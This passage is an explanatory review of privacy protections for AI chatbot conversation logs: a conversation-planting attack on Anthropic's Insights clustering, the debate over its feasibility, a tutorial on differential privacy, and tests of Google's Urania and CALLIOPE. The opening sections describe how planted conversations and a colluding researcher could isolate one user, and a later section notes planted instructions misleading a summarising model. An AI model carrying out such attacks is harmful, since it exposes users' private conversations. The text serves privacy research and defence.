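Annamalai and colleagues believe that planting could also defeat OpenAI's minimum of 100 users, though they have not tested this. The attack would be harder than it is against Insights. Insights groups similar texts, so a cluster of planted conversations can draw in one target and nobody else. An OpenAI group such as "users in Texas aged 25 to 34" contains many thousands of real people, and planted accounts can't remove them. Planting would matter mainly for rare combinations of labels that would otherwise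 fall below the minimum, and the attacker would learn only a label.

### Could someone do this to the real system?

Annamalai and colleagues reported the attack to Anthropic, which acknowledged the risk but questioned whether anyone could carry it out. In its appendix, Anthropic calls planting conversations possible but "far out of proportion to the reward". It announces the sampling period only after a study, so an attacker would not know when to plant conversations or what question the researchers were asking. Enough of the planted conversations would also have to be picked at random from Claude's heavy traffic, end up in the same group, and get past the automatic check and the staff who read the summaries.

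Random sampling is probably the strongest of these obstacles. Suppose a study samples 1% of the conversations in its period. The attacker would have to plant about 4,900 conversations to get 49 into the sample. However many they planted, the target's own conversation would still have only a 1% chance of being included. Even if the attack worked on 2% of the targets in the sample, it would expose only about one in 5,000 of the people the attacker tried it on. Someone who discusses the same illness in many conversations would be at greater risk.

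Annamalai and colleagues reply that privacy should not depend on how hard it is to send many conversations. They estimate that the attack could take millions of conversations, but they point to Anthropic's own reports of people misusing Claude on a large scale. Tamkin and colleagues had already found networks of automated accounts on Claude in 2024. This finding supports both sides, since it shows that people can create such accounts and that Anthropic can find them. Insights itself detected the networks by grouping similar conversations from different accounts.

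They also argue that opening Insights to outside researchers creates a new kind of attacker. A researcher writes the questions, may know roughly when the sampling will happen, and could tell someone else. Anthropic hopes to expand the programme (*Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*, 2026), which would give more people this knowledge.

Annamalai and colleagues are partly right that neither the audit nor Anthropic's report considered a researcher who also plants conversations. The report discusses outsiders who plant conversations and researchers with bad intentions, but it treats them separately. It argues that a dishonest researcher could do harm only through the design of the study, which Anthropic reviews and tries out on WildChat first. This overlooks a researcher who submits an innocent question and then plants conversations to exploit it. That person would know what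 to plant, though the planted conversations would still have to be included in the random sample.

Both sides agree that planted conversations can isolate someone in principle, so further tests on a small copy would do little to resolve the disagreement. An outside team could instead invent targets and plant conversations around them on the live service during a real study, using only what a participating researcher would know. The test would show how many of the team's accounts Anthropic blocked, how many planted conversations reached the sample, and whether the checker and the staff caught any leaks.

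A simpler test would add invented targets and planted conversations directly to a copy of a real sample of 250,000 conversations, using Anthropic's current models and minimum group size. It would measure how often the attack works once the planted conversations are in the sample, but not how hard it is to get them there. To estimate that difficulty, outsiders would need to know what share of traffic each study samples. The test would also need many targets, because finding no leaks among 300 would rule out only leak rates above about 1%.

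## What does differential privacy guarantee?

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can affect the result of an analysis. The developer adds randomness so that every possible result is almost as likely without a given person's data as with it. Someone who sees the result therefore learns little about whether the analysis included that person's data. This guards against an attacker who plants conversations around a target, because that attack relies on one extra conversation deciding whether the system publishes a summary.

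The guarantee applies to the process that produces a result, not to the result itself. A published figure of 412 looks the same whether or not the publisher added noise to it, so outsiders have to inspect the process or trust the publisher's account of it.

### The definition

Two logs are neighbours if they differ in one unit of data. If the unit is everything from one user, a log that includes the nurse's conversations and the same log without them are neighbours.

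Let M be a process that involves some randomness, such as counting users and adding a random number. M satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbouring logs D₁ and D₂ and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S]

The left side is the probability that M gives a result in S when it runs on D₁. This probability can be at most e^ε times the probability for D₂, where e is about 2.718. Either log can be D₁, so the nurse's data cannot raise or lower the probability of any result by more than this factor. The factor is about 1.1 when ε is 0.1, 2.7 when ε is 1, and 148 when ε is 5.

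S can be any set of results, such as all those that would persuade the nurse's manager that she takes lithium. If the chance of such a result is 1 in 1,000 without her conversations in the data, then at ε = 1 it is at most about 2.7 in 1,000 with them.

Damien Desfontaines's *Differential privacy in (a bit) more detail* illustrates the definition with a survey about drug use. A developer could use the same method to ask people whether they have ever discussed self-harm with its chatbot. Each person secretly flips a coin. On heads, they answer truthfully. On tails, they flip again and answer yes for heads and no for tails. Someone who has discussed self-harm will say yes 75% of the time, and someone who hasn't will say yes 25% of the time. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, or about e^1.1, so the survey satisfies the definition with ε of about 1.1.

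No single answer proves anything about the person who gave it, but the total can be used to estimate the true share of people whose answer is yes. If 400 of 1,000 people say yes, about 250 of those answers came from the second coin. The other 150 came from the roughly 500 people who answered truthfully, so the true share is about 30%.

### Adding noise to a count

A developer that already holds the logs can get a more accurate answer by counting first and adding noise once, to the total. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2006) showed how much noise this takes. The amount depends on the calculation's sensitivity, which is the most that adding or removing one unit of data can change the result.

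Suppose 412 users in a log asked about self-harm. Each user counts once, however often they raised the subject, so removing one of them lowers the count to 411 and the sensitivity is 1. The Laplace mechanism adds a random number x drawn from a distribution with the density

(ε/2) e^(−ε|x|)

This curve peaks at zero and falls away equally on both sides. For a sensitivity other than 1, the developer divides ε by the sensitivity in this formula, so a higher sensitivity spreads the noise more widely.

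To see why this satisfies the definition, compare how likely the developer is to publish some number y with and without one of the 412 users. The densities are (ε/2)e^(−ε|y − 412|) and (ε/2)e^(−ε|y − 411|). Dividing one by the other gives

e^(ε(|y − 411| − |y − 412|))

The distances from y to 411 and to 412 can differ by at most 1, so this ratio always lies between e^(−ε) and e^ε.

The chance that the noise exceeds t in either direction is e^(−εt), so 95% of the time it is smaller than about 3/ε. At ε = 1 the published count will usually be within 3 of the truth, and at ε = 0.1 within 30. The noise does not depend on the number of users. An error of 30 hardly matters in a count of 41,200, is tolerable in a count of 412, and would hide a form of misuse that only three people attempted.

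### What ε means for an attacker's suspicions

An attacker starts with some suspicion that a person is in the data and revises it after seeing the release. In another article, Desfontaines expresses the limit on this change in betting odds:

odds after ≤ e^ε × odds before

A suspicion of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. With ε = 1, the odds can rise to at most 2.718 to 99, which is a probability of 2.718/101.718, or about 2.7%. The table gives the limit for other values of ε and the noise that the Laplace mechanism would add to the count of users who asked about self-harm.

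| ε | 95% of noise is within | A 1% suspicion can rise to at most | A 50% suspicion can rise to at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 75 | 1.04% | 51% |
| 0.1 | 30 | 1.1% | 52% |
| 1 | 3 | 2.7% | 73% |
| 4 | 0.75 | 36% | 98% |
| 10 | 0.3 | 99.6% | Over 99.9% |
| 25 | 0.12 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

At ε = 25 the bound guarantees almost no privacy, since it allows an attacker to go from a vague suspicion to near certainty. That could happen with this count, because the noise is so small that rounding the published number to the nearest whole number almost always gives the true count. An attacker who knew about the other 411 users could then tell whether the target was the 412th.

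A process with a large ε may leak less than ε allows, because ε is an upper limit and the proof behind it may be cautious. But the guarantee is then too weak to show that people are safe, so the developer has to show this another way, such as by testing attacks.

An attacker can reach the limit even when ε is small. If the target is one of the 412, the noise puts the published number above 412 half the time. Any such number multiplies by exactly e^ε the odds a fully informed attacker gives to the target being included. An attacker who is unsure about the other users learns less, because that uncertainty acts like extra noise.

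The table covers suspicions about whether someone is in the data. For suspicions about what their conversations contain, the general limit is 2ε, because changing someone's data takes two steps, removing one version and adding another.

### The meaning of δ

Many systems use a weaker definition, (ε, δ)-differential privacy, which adds a small number δ to the limit:

Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S] + δ

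When δ is zero, a result that is impossible without the nurse's data is also impossible with it. When δ is 10⁻⁵, such a result may occur with a probability of up to 1 in 100,000. Developers accept a nonzero δ partly because it lets them use Gaussian (bell-curve) noise, which often keeps the figures more accurate when they publish many at once.

δ has to be very small compared with the number of people in the data. Near and Darais (2023), in a draft of *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), give the example of a process that picks one of n people at random and publishes all their data. It satisfies the definition if δ is more than 1/n. Similarly, a process that gave each user a 1 in 100,000 chance of having their full transcripts published would satisfy it at δ = 10⁻⁵, and in a log of a million users it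 would expose about ten people.

Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2014) proved in *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy* that the guarantee is meaningful when δ is smaller than about ε²/n. For n = 1,000,000 users and ε = 0.1, this threshold is about 10⁻⁸.

*Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) warns that people often misinterpret δ, which is easy to mistake for the probability of a total privacy failure. With Gaussian noise, δ must be above zero because a few extreme results exceed the e^ε limit, but most exceed it only slightly and none reveals anyone's transcript. For releases of many statistics, Near and Darais recommend variants of the definition that rule out sudden total failures. One of these, zero-concentrated differential privacy, measures privacy loss with a number called ρ (rho).

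Publishers often convert ρ to ε so that people can compare systems, but the resulting ε depends on which δ they choose. In an example from Near and Darais, ρ = 0.1 corresponds to ε = 1.45 if δ is 10⁻² and to ε = 4.39 if δ is 10⁻²⁰. Both pairs of ε and δ describe the same protection, so people can compare two ε values fairly only if δ is the same.

### Side information and later analysis

Unlike k-anonymity, differential privacy does not require the developer to guess what an attacker knows, because the inequality holds for every pair of neighbouring logs. The best-informed attacker possible knows every record except the nurse's. The logs with and without her record are neighbours, so even this attacker's odds that her record is there can change by a factor of at most e^ε. The manager's knowledge of the quarrel and the night shifts may make him suspicious from the start, but it can't increase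 that factor.

The same reasoning applies to planted conversations. Suppose the minimum group size is 50 and an attacker plants 49 conversations. If the system adds Laplace noise with ε = 0.1 to the group's size before comparing it with 50, the group has a 50% chance of being published if it includes the target's conversation and a 45% chance if it doesn't, so the attacker learns very little from seeing it published. The noise protects only the decision to publish. A description of the group would need separate protection, since it could still repeat what the target wrote.

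Kasiviswanathan and Smith made precise the claim that differential privacy's guarantee holds regardless of an attacker's side information. They compared what an attacker would conclude from the real release with what the same attacker would conclude if the publisher had replaced one person's record with a blank one. When ε is small, the two conclusions are close, whatever the attacker believed beforehand.

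Nothing anyone does with the output later can weaken the guarantee, as long as they do not go back to the raw data. Suppose someone rounds a noisy count to the nearest hundred. The probability of getting 400 is the sum of the probabilities of all the counts that round to 400. Including the nurse's data can multiply each of these probabilities by at most e^ε, so their sum also changes by at most that factor. The same argument works for any other calculation, including one that combines the count with a staff list or gives it to a language model.

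This property, called post-processing, lets a developer tidy its results, for instance by changing a count of −2 to zero. *Urania* relies on it when a model writes descriptions from keywords that a differentially private step has already chosen. It also means that the protection does not weaken as AI improves. Models in 2030 may be able to identify someone from a redacted transcript that today's models cannot, but the limit on what a noisy count reveals about any one person will be the same.

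### One conversation or one person?

The unit of privacy determines which logs count as neighbours, and so what the guarantee covers. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, a Google study of image requests to Gemini, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) report a total ε of at most 0.04. This is a very strong guarantee, but it applies to a single conversation, not to all of a user's conversations together.

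The guarantee is much weaker for a user with 100 conversations in such a dataset. Removing one conversation could change the probability of a result by a factor of up to e^0.04, so removing all 100 could change it by a factor of up to e^(100 × 0.04) = e⁴, or about 55. The user as a whole therefore has a guarantee of only ε = 4, and a 1% suspicion about them could rise to 36%.

How much this matters depends on how many conversations mention the secret. If the nurse mentioned lithium in only one conversation, ε = 0.04 limits what anyone can learn about that mention. If she asked about it every week for two years, an attacker who wants to know whether she takes it can learn from about 100 conversations, and the limit is about ε = 4. When a guarantee includes a δ, the δ grows even faster with the number of conversations. For ten conversations at ε = 1 each, the standard formula multiplies δ by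 about 80,000.

To test whether a unit of privacy is large enough, Near and Darais suggest that the developer write down two situations an attacker might want to tell apart, such as "she has never asked about lithium" and "she asks about it every week". If the two resulting logs are not neighbours, the stated ε does not apply to that secret. Near and Darais recommend the user as the default unit and consider the choice of unit in many ways more important than the value of ε.

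To protect users rather than individual conversations, a developer can limit how much each user contributes. If it counts conversations about self-harm and keeps at most five per user, one user can change the count by up to five, so the count needs five times as much noise. At ε = 1, the noise would change the count by at most 15, instead of 3, 95% of the time. A limit of 100 would keep more of the data but raise that figure to 300. A low limit also makes heavy users look like occasional ones, which is a problem for anyone studying heavy use. Counting the users who had such conversations avoids the extra noise, but it doesn't show how many conversations there were.

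Some developers reset the limit every day or month. A daily limit protects what the nurse did on one Tuesday, but not a habit that shows up every day. Desfontaines compares two processes, one with ε = 0.2 per user per day and the other with ε = 3 per user per month. The daily process protects any single day better, but its ε adds up to 6 over 30 days, so it protects the month less well.

Developers usually count each account as a separate "user", so the ε for someone with one work account and one home account could be twice the stated value.

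### Repeated studies

Each study of the same people weakens their protection. If two studies add their noise independently, the probability of a given pair of results is the product of the two separate probabilities. The nurse's data can multiply the first probability by up to e^ε₁ and the second by up to e^ε₂, so it can multiply the product by up to e^(ε₁ + ε₂). The ε values therefore add up. A developer that publishes a monthly report with ε = 0.5 will reach a total ε of 12 after two years for anyone who appears in every report.

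A developer can set a maximum total ε in advance, called a privacy budget, and stop answering queries when it runs out. Without a budget, a researcher could ask for the same count 100 times and average the answers. At ε = 0.1 per answer, a single answer is usually within 30 of the true count, but the average would usually be within 3, and the total ε would be 10.

LinkedIn uses differential privacy in a system that lets marketers ask about the people who view their content, as Desfontaines describes in *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*. Each query has ε = 0.15, and LinkedIn limits each analyst to a total ε of 34.9 a month. It also reuses the same noise when someone repeats a query on the same day, so averaging those answers doesn't reduce the noise. Two analysts who pooled their answers could still exceed the limit for one.

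Adding the ε values gives a safe total, but often an overly cautious one. For 100 studies at ε = 0.1, the sum is 10. Under the rules for zero-concentrated differential privacy, the same studies also satisfy ε = 5.3 with δ = 10⁻⁵, because they are unlikely all to leak as much as possible about the same person. The values also don't need to be added when each user appears in only one of the results. If a developer assigns every user to one country and publishes a count for each country at ε = 1, the whole table has ε = 1.

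The ε values of separate releases add up, a rule known as composition. This rule holds even when publishers do not coordinate, whereas k-anonymity can fail in that case. If two AI companies each publish statistics with ε = 1 for every user, someone who uses both chatbots has a combined guarantee of ε = 2. But no one is responsible for keeping that total low.

The calculation covers only differentially private releases. If the developer also publishes an exact table from the same logs, the noise in its other reports does not protect the people in that table.

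### Random sampling

Analysing a random sample lowers ε, because each person's data probably plays no part in the result. If each person has a probability q of entering the sample, and the analysis of the sample has ε₀, then the guarantee for the whole log is

ε = ln(1 + q(e^ε₀ − 1))

A 1% sample reduces an ε₀ of 1 to about 0.017. The proportional reduction shrinks as ε₀ grows. The same sample reduces 10 to 5.4 and 25 to 20.4, which is still too large to be useful.

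The lower value holds only while nobody knows who is in the sample. If the manager finds out that the developer selected the nurse, the guarantee against him goes back to ε₀. He could find out if the developer published a list of the conversation IDs used, or if it chose every account whose number ended in 07 and he knew the nurse's number. Tucker-Ray and colleagues used Poisson sampling, which selects each conversation independently at random, so an attacker who discovered that one conversation was in the sample would learn nothing about whether the others were.

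Reusing a sample also weakens the privacy guarantee. Ten studies with ε₀ = 1, each on a fresh 1% sample, have a total ε of about 0.17. If all ten use the same sample, the developer has to add up the ε₀ values before applying the formula, and the total is 5.4. The total is higher because anyone drawn into the shared sample appears in all ten studies, whereas with fresh samples they would have to be drawn ten times.

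Desfontaines describes a project that got this calculation wrong when sharing data from the energy company OhmConnect. The analysis had ε₀ = 6.8 and used a sample of 12.4% of users. The project's technical paper multiplied the two numbers and reported ε = 0.843, but multiplication is a good approximation only when ε₀ is small. The correct formula gives 4.72, which means one user's data could change the probability of a result by a factor of 112, not 2.3. The technical paper also mentions a different sampling method, to which the formula may not apply. If it doesn't, ε would be the full 6.8.

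Sampling without noise provides almost no protection. If a developer publishes a random 1% of its transcripts unchanged, anyone whose transcript appears is completely exposed. The release satisfies differential privacy only with a δ of at least 0.01.

### Values in real use

Desfontaines lists dozens of projects whose publishers have disclosed both ε and the unit. The table shows some of them, along with the Google study.

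| Release | ε | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Google's study of Gemini image requests | 0.04 | One conversation |
| Microsoft's data on US broadband coverage | 0.2 | One user |
| Wikimedia's page views by country, since February 2023 | 0.72 (δ = 10⁻⁵) | One user on one day |
| Google's data on searches about symptoms | 1.68 | One user on one day |
| Apple's emoji suggestions | 4 | One user on one day |
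| Israel's data on births in 2014 | 9.98 | One birth |
| Microsoft's data on victims of trafficking | 12 (δ = 5.8 × 10⁻⁶) | One victim |
| Apple's suggestions of new words | 16 | One user on one day |
| LinkedIn's system for marketers | 34.9 (δ = 7 × 10⁻⁹) | One user, for one analyst in one month |

The rows are not in order of safety. Microsoft's broadband data has a larger ε than the Google study, but its guarantee covers everything from a user, so it better protects anyone with more than five conversations. Apple's figures are not directly comparable with the others because Apple adds noise on each person's device before collecting the data. An attacker who sees only the combined totals would learn less than Apple's figures suggest.

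In their draft, Near and Darais treat an ε of 1 or less as strong protection in most cases. They note that many real systems use values between 1 and 20, and that some of the larger values have given little real protection in experiments. They set no upper limit because the effect of ε depends heavily on the situation.

In March 2025, NIST published its final guidelines for evaluating differential privacy claims, by Near, Darais and colleagues, which are the current US guidance. They are intended partly to help organisations judge a vendor's claim that its software makes re-identification impossible. According to NIST, they are more precise than the draft and include flow charts and sample code, but they offer no general answer to how much accuracy a publisher should give up for privacy.

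A developer that says only that its statistics are "differentially private" has not given readers enough information to judge how strong the guarantee is. They also need to know ε, δ, the unit of protection, the total privacy loss over all releases about the same people, who can see the raw data, and what software produced the results. *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (2025) notes that this information mostly reaches the public through scattered papers, blog posts and talks. Harvard's engineering school describes a public registry meant to gather it in one place, with self-reported figures from Apple, Microsoft and South Korea's statistics office.

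### Conclusions about groups

Differential privacy does not stop people from drawing conclusions about a group and applying them to its members. Suppose a study of chatbot logs finds that 60% of night-shift nurses who ask about tremors take lithium. A manager who has seen a night-shift nurse's hands shake would then think she probably takes lithium, even if she had never used the chatbot.

Dwork (2011) defends this gap as deliberate, using the example of a smoker called Mary. A study shows that smoking causes cancer, and Mary's insurance premiums rise. This harm comes from the finding rather than her participation, because her premiums would have risen whether or not her data was in the study. She also benefits, since the finding leads her to join a programme to stop smoking.

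A study must reveal something about groups to be useful. A safety researcher, for example, may want to know whether teenagers discuss self-harm with a chatbot more often than adults do. Kasiviswanathan and Smith point to earlier proofs that no useful release of data can meet the stronger standard of leaving every possible attacker's beliefs about every person unchanged.

The reply is convincing about what a mathematical guarantee should cover, but it does not show that every finding is harmless to publish. A developer still has to consider whether a statistic will expose a recognisable group to suspicion, and ε does not help with that decision.

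Very small groups are a partial exception, because the noise gives them some protection. If all five chatbot users at the dialysis unit asked about lithium, removing all five would change the data by five units, so the guarantee for this shared fact is 5ε. At ε = 0.1 that is 0.5, and the noise would easily hide whether the true count was five or zero. At ε = 1 it is 5, and a reader could often tell which of the two counts was true.

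### Secrets in many people's records

The guarantee for a secret weakens with each additional user who mentions it. Suppose 300 engineers at one company paste documents containing the code name of an unannounced product into a chatbot. If the unit of protection is one user and ε is 0.1, each engineer has strong protection, but the code name appears in 300 users' data, so its guarantee is only ε = 300 × 0.1 = 30. A system that publishes common phrases could publish the name without violating differential privacy, because the name would be almost as common if any one engineer had not used the chatbot.

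People who never used the chatbot can lose protection in the same way. Suppose twelve hospital employees ask for help with complaints about the nurse's manager, and each gives his name. He has no account, so no unit of privacy covers all the data about him. Removing one employee's data still leaves eleven others who mention him. With ε = 1 per user, the fact that his staff complain about him is protected only at ε = 12, which allows the twelve employees' data to change the probability of any output by a factor of up to about 160,000.

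A developer could in principle define the unit as everything that concerns one person, whoever wrote it. The developer would then have to find every passage about the manager, including those that call him "my boss" or use a nickname. Redaction tools miss many plainly written names, so a guarantee that relied on this search would be no more reliable than those tools.

### Raw logs and faulty software

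Differential privacy limits what published results reveal, but it does not protect the original transcripts, which stay on the developer's servers. A thief who copies them can read the nurse's question about lithium in full, however much noise was added to the published counts. Near and Darais write that a breach of the raw data completely cancels the guarantee, and slides on NIST's guidelines list a hacked server among the main hazards.

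Adding noise before the data reaches the company, as Apple does, reduces this risk for simple statistics. It would not work for conversations, because a chatbot that runs on the developer's servers needs the user's actual words to answer.

The guarantee also holds only if the software does what the proof describes. Suppose a developer adds noise to the number of users who raised each topic, but lists only the topics that somebody raised. From the entry "lithium and dialysis work: −2", the manager can infer that at least one person asked about it, even though the count is noisy. The developer can prevent this by writing the list of topics before looking at the logs, or by publishing only topics whose noisy count passes a threshold, which requires a small nonzero δ. If each user contributes one topic, a threshold of about 14 is enough for ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶.

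Real projects have made similar mistakes or left steps out of the calculation. Desfontaines notes that one of LinkedIn's job market reports includes an early step without differential privacy, which rules out an exact guarantee. Facebook left regions with fewer than 300 users out of its pandemic maps, apparently without adding noise to that decision. Israel's health ministry reused code from two public libraries for its data on births and had to fix vulnerabilities in the process. Near and Darais nevertheless advise developers to use well-tested libraries, because a company's own code is more likely to contain undiscovered errors.

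## Can findings or transcripts be released with differential privacy?

A developer can publish differentially private descriptions of what people do with its chatbot, though these tend to be vague and miss rare topics. It can also publish invented transcripts, but not readable real ones, because differential privacy requires that the same text be almost as likely to appear if the conversation had never taken place.

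### How Urania describes groups of conversations

Google's *Urania* groups similar conversations and describes each group, as Anthropic Insights does. In *Urania*, though, the model writing the descriptions receives only keywords chosen through noisy counts, and nothing from any single conversation. The table lists each step and the ε it used in the main experiments.

| Step | What the system does | ε |
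|---|---|---|
| Make a keyword list | Selects about 200 keywords that many conversations share | 1 |
| Find centres | Turns a one-sentence summary of each conversation into numbers, then calculates cluster centres with added noise | 2–10 |
| Measure clusters | Assigns each conversation to the nearest centre, adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips the small ones | 1 |
| Count keywords | Has a model pick up to five keywords from the list for each of a sample of conversations, then adds noise to each keyword's count | 1–5 |
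| Describe | Has a model write a title and two sentences from the cluster's commonest keywords | 0 |

Ordinary clustering moves each centre to the average of the conversations around it, so one unusual conversation can pull a centre towards itself or get a centre of its own. The noise in the second step limits this pull. Urania never publishes which conversation went to which centre, because that list would have no protection.

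For the nurse's conversation, the model might pick "employment", "workplace communication", "health care", "medication" and "letter writing". It can't pick "lithium" or "Christmas rota" unless those words are on the list.

The keyword list also needs protection, since the entry "dialysis rota" would reveal that somebody had written about one. Urania therefore keeps only keywords whose noisy count passes a threshold, and a model then cuts the remaining keywords to about 200. With ε = 1, δ = 10⁻⁶ and five keywords per conversation, the paper's formula gives a threshold of 66 conversations. A keyword that came only from the nurse would pass about once in five million attempts. A developer can avoid the threshold by taking keywords from a public collection such as WildChat, but that list will lack topics that are new or specific to the developer's own users.

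The ε values add up because all the steps use the same conversations. In the main experiments, the strictest setting totals 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 5 and the loosest totals 10 + 5 + 1 + 1 = 17. Using thousands of clusters does not raise the total, because each conversation belongs to only one. The paper calls the strictest setting "high privacy", but at ε = 5 an attacker's suspicion could still rise from 1% to 60%. All these guarantees apply to a single conversation, not to a user's conversations as a whole.

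The last step does not weaken the privacy guarantee because the describing model works only from results that are already protected. In Insights, the equivalent model reads 50 summaries of real conversations, so it can repeat a detail from one of them or follow an instruction that an attacker has planted there. Urania's describing model receives no such text. A planted instruction could still mislead the model that picks keywords, but the system counts only words on the list, and at most five per conversation.

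Noise can also put false keywords into a description. With five keywords per conversation and ε = 1 for this step, the noise is usually within 15, and about two of the 200 keywords will reach a count of 20 or more even if nobody in the cluster used them. These false counts hardly matter if the system samples several hundred conversations from a cluster, but with a sample of 30 they could change the description's topic.

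### Fewer topics, yet a judge prefers the summaries

The paper tested Urania on LMSYS-Chat-1M and compared its descriptions with those of a simplified copy of Insights that adds no noise. Topic coverage is the share of topics in the copy's descriptions that also appear in Urania's. A language model also read individual conversations and chose which system's description fitted each one better.

| Total ε | Topic coverage | Comparisons in which the judge preferred Urania |
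|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0.723 | 62% |
| 14 | 0.461 | 65% |
| 8 | 0.271 | 69% |
| 5 | 0.078 | 64% |

Across all the settings tested, including other ways of making the keyword list, the judge preferred Urania in 62–70% of comparisons. Yet at the strictest setting, Urania lost more than nine tenths of the topics, and the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300.

Both results can hold because coverage weights all topics equally, while the judge's preference weights all conversations equally. Suppose 1,000 conversations cover 20 topics, and only ten of them are about dialysis. If the private system omits that topic, coverage falls by 5%, but the loss can affect at most 1% of the judge's comparisons. Broad descriptions also have an advantage when a judge looks at one conversation at a time. "Help with workplace problems" fits every conversation in its cluster, while a more specific description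 may be wrong for some of them.

The judge was also choosing between two poor descriptions. When a model scored each description on its own, from 1 to 5, both systems averaged below 1.4. In one example, a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian. The copy of Insights put this under "Russian Language Support and Communication", and Urania put it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". According to the paper, human readers might judge such mistakes more harshly than the model did.

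Noise in the clustering step causes most of the loss. Without noise, the same method had a coverage of 0.907, so relying on keywords loses only about a tenth of the topics. As ε falls, the software finds fewer usable cluster centres, and some are so far from any real conversation that no conversations are assigned to them. Between the two loosest settings, the number of clusters fell by only 11% but coverage fell by 36%, which suggests certain kinds of conversation disappear together.

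#### Doing without private clustering

*CALLIOPE* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026) replaces clustering with topics proposed by a language model. One model summarises each conversation and lists its keywords, and the system keeps the keywords whose noisy counts are high enough. A model then suggests topics from these keywords, and another pass sorts the conversations into them. Repeating the process within each topic produces subtopics.

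The ε values add up by level, because each conversation follows only one branch, so adding levels leaves less ε for each. Suppose a developer has ε = 1 for two levels and splits each level's share evenly between counting keywords and measuring topics. With five keywords per conversation and δ = 10⁻⁶ overall, a keyword needs to appear in roughly 250 conversations to have an even chance of being kept. With one level and all the ε used for keywords, it would need to appear in about 66.

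When ε is very small, few or no keywords survive, and the model relies on its general knowledge of the subject. The topics become broader but still make sense, whereas Urania's clusters become partly random. A reader therefore can't tell from a sensible list of topics whether it came from the data or from the model's general knowledge, and only the noisy counts show whether anyone raised those topics.

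Cohen and colleagues tested both systems at ε values of 0.1, 1 and 10. A judge matched conversations to CALLIOPE's descriptions more accurately than to Urania's, and CALLIOPE did better when human raters compared the two side by side. Urania did worse even though its total ε in these tests was twice the stated value. However, the six datasets consisted of short requests, banking questions, tweets, film reviews and news articles, so the advantage may differ on long AI chats. CALLIOPE also costs more to run, at about $175 on the largest dataset compared with $40 for Urania. Both systems protect single conversations.

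### Testing Urania with planted conversations

An auditor can test a privacy guarantee by planting an invented conversation in some runs of a system but not in others, and then trying to tell the runs apart from their output. Let T be the share of runs with the planted conversation in which the auditor detects it, and F the share of other runs in which the auditor raises a false alarm. The definition of differential privacy then implies

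ε ≥ ln((T − δ) / F)

If the auditor detects the conversation in 40% of the runs that include it and raises a false alarm in 1% of the runs that leave it out, ε must be at least 3.7. A failed attack is much weaker evidence about ε, because a better attack might succeed.

Urania reports a small test of this kind with about 100 invented conversations on food, travel, homework and health. Half of the 200 runs included one sensitive medical conversation, and the attacker checked how closely any published description resembled it. The score was the chance that a run with the sensitive conversation looked more suspicious than a run without it, so random guessing would score 0.5. The attack scored 0.53 against Urania at ε = 21 and 0.58 against the version without noise.

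This test provides little evidence about either system. With 100 runs of each kind, chance alone can shift a score by about 0.08, so the attack may not have worked even on the unprotected copy. The test was also too small to challenge the stated guarantee. Even a perfect attack, with no false alarms in 100 runs, would have proved only that ε was at least 3.5, because the true false-alarm rate could still be about 3%.

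Annamalai and colleagues tried a stronger attack on Urania, which had extracted diseases from their copy of Insights. They made Urania as vulnerable as they could by using the list of possible diseases as its keyword list. The table shows how often the attacker was right when it found a description that seemed to match the target and named a disease.

| Models in the system | Urania, ε = 25 | Urania, ε = 50 | Copy of Insights |
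|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 51% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma | 15% | 71% | 100% |
| Llama | 35% | 58% | 100% |
| Claude | 48% | 65% | 100% |

A disease named in an Insights summary almost certainly came from the target. In Urania, the noise can add a disease that nobody in the cluster mentioned, so an attacker who finds one can't be sure it is real. At ε = 50, the noise was too weak to cause much doubt in some set-ups, and with the Qwen models the attacker was always right.

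The results at ε = 25 are better than the guarantee requires, which allows one conversation to multiply an attacker's odds by about 72 billion. This attack fell short of that limit, but another might come closer. Annamalai and colleagues chose such high values of ε to compare Urania with the automatic checker in Insights, and they consider those values inadequate for real use. However, an ordinary list of 200 keywords would contain few diseases, and a disease that is not on the list cannot leak.

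### Google's study of image requests

Google has used Urania on real conversations to study how people create and edit images with Gemini. Tucker-Ray and colleagues analysed a random sample of 2.1 million conversations from early 2026, containing more than 5.2 million prompts. They published about 800 clusters, with titles such as "Restaurant Menu Design with Food Images and Pricing", and measured how often users in each cluster made each of 21 kinds of request, such as changing the lighting or removing an object. They also dropped clusters with fewer than 50 conversations.

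The total ε of at most 0.04 for each conversation, with δ = 0, covers "all statistics reported in this paper". These include the rates for the 21 features and the comparisons between countries, but not any unpublished analyses by Google.

It is unclear whether this figure covers the cluster titles. The introduction applies it to "all aggregate statistics", and a title is not a statistic. The clustering method in the original Urania paper also allows a nonzero δ, which would be hard to reconcile with a total δ of zero. The titles may have a separate guarantee, or Google may have changed the clustering step.

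Much of the protection probably comes from the random sampling. The paper's privacy statement does not give the sampling rate, but the sample was a small fraction of all use. The formula for sampling implies that the analysis itself had an ε of about 1.6 if the rate was 1%, or about 3.7 if it was 0.1%. Those higher values would apply against an attacker who knew that a particular conversation was in the sample.

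Sampling also let Google add much less noise, which is how a study with such a small ε could produce usable results. Without sampling, noise at ε = 0.04 would usually change even a single count by up to 75, enough to obscure the figures for a country with little more than 100 relevant conversations. Some comparisons are still too fine to trust. The study ranks Somalia above Malaysia for requests to change the lighting, at 28.4% and 28.3%, without margins of error. Tucker-Ray and colleagues describe their results as directional rather than precise.

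They also could not read conversations to check the model's labels. Noise is only one source of error in such a study, and ε gives no information about the others. For example, if a model mislabels sarcastic requests as serious, changing ε will not correct this.

A secret that appears in thousands of conversations could still become a keyword, so Tucker-Ray and colleagues overstate the guarantee when they write that it makes it impossible for the model to reveal sensitive data.

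### Letting outsiders check the software

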